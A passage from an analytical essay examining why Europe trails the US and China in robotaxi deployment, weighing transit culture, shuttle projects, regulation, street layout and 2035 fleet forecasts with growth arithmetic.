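Katanich's experts attribute Europe's slower adoption of robotaxis to a stronger public transport culture as well as stricter safety rules. Public transport probably matters because people with a good tram service have less use for a robotaxi, and officials who already pay for buses tend to want automated buses. In *Hands off*, Flaherty (2025) describes ten years of European projects with shuttles and full-sized buses, from Paris to Dunfermline, while American companies worked on taxis. Counting only robotaxis therefore understates Europe's work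 on self-driving vehicles.

The shuttles haven't been very successful in Europe either. Lopez (2026), in *Made in Europe but wanted elsewhere*, reports that the MiCa, an eight-seat autonomous shuttle built entirely in the EU, finds its biggest markets in Japan, the Middle East and the United States. If European companies can make such a vehicle but have to sell it abroad, technology can't be the whole problem. But the MiCa has a top speed of 25 km/h, so a manufacturer that can build it is still a long way from building a car that can drive to the airport.

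In an AFP report that Travel Tomorrow drew on, the mobility specialist Hervé de Tréglodé said that companies prefer profitable city centres, while local authorities would rather they served badly connected suburbs and rural areas. The London Assembly's interest in Oslo's model reflects the same disagreement.

**Street layout** is the weakest explanation. Narrow, old streets make driving harder, but Verne treats Zagreb's cobbled lanes as useful training, and Claims Journal's reporter rode in a car that overtook slow traffic and swerved smoothly around a manhole. Verne runs its driverless tests on the airport route instead, which suggests that a company can start on a city's easier roads, and European cities have plenty of those.

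Lithuania's experience offers some evidence that looser rules alone wouldn't close the gap. LRT reports that the country had earlier presented itself as an innovator in self-driving transport, but major manufacturers showed little interest and significant investment never arrived. Lithuania has fewer than three million people, though, so companies might have ignored it whatever its laws.

Common rules would probably help more than looser ones. Verne told AFP that it was in discussions with 11 cities in the EU, Britain and the Middle East. If it has to prove the same car safe all over again in each country, the cost rises with each one, and only large companies can afford it. One demanding assessment that every country accepted would cost less than several lax ones. It would also address part of ETSC's objection, if governments agreed on the standard before accepting each other's approvals.

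Europe is behind in driverless taxis, and fragmented rules are one reason it could stay behind. But the shortage of European developers explains its late start much better than the rules do. The delay is serious if the EU wants to protect its car industry, but a city worried mainly about traffic may benefit from learning from other places' early mistakes.

### Fleet forecasts for 2035

Forecasters expect Europe to remain behind. The consultancy BCG predicts about three million robotaxis worldwide by 2035, with 850,000 in China, 350,000 in the United States and 120,000 in Europe. The IEA forecasts 700,000 to three million worldwide, in 40 to 80 major cities. Goldman Sachs expects around six million, according to an AFP report in Tuoi Tre News.

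BCG sells advice to companies and governments that are deciding whether to invest, and Goldman Sachs makes money when investors fund and trade technology companies, so both have a reason to highlight large forecasts. The IEA, which governments fund, has no robotaxi business to promote and studies robotaxis because they could affect energy use. Its forecast is the least precise, which seems appropriate because Goldman's figure is more than eight times the bottom of the IEA's range.

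All three expect very fast growth. The world fleet would have to grow by about 56 to 81% a year for ten years to get from 8,000 cars at the end of 2025 to the IEA's range. It more than doubled in 2025, but doubling is much easier when a fleet is small.

Reaching BCG's European figure of 120,000 cars by 2035 would require even faster growth. London's 15 approved cars, Zagreb's ten or so and Madrid's 20 make about 45, and that total would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year for nine years. Reaching 120,000 would also require a change in EU law. At the limit of 1,500 cars a year, one approved model would take 80 years to supply that many. If the limit applies to each model separately, as EU limits on small production runs normally do, manufacturers would need about nine models, all selling their full allowance every year from 2027.
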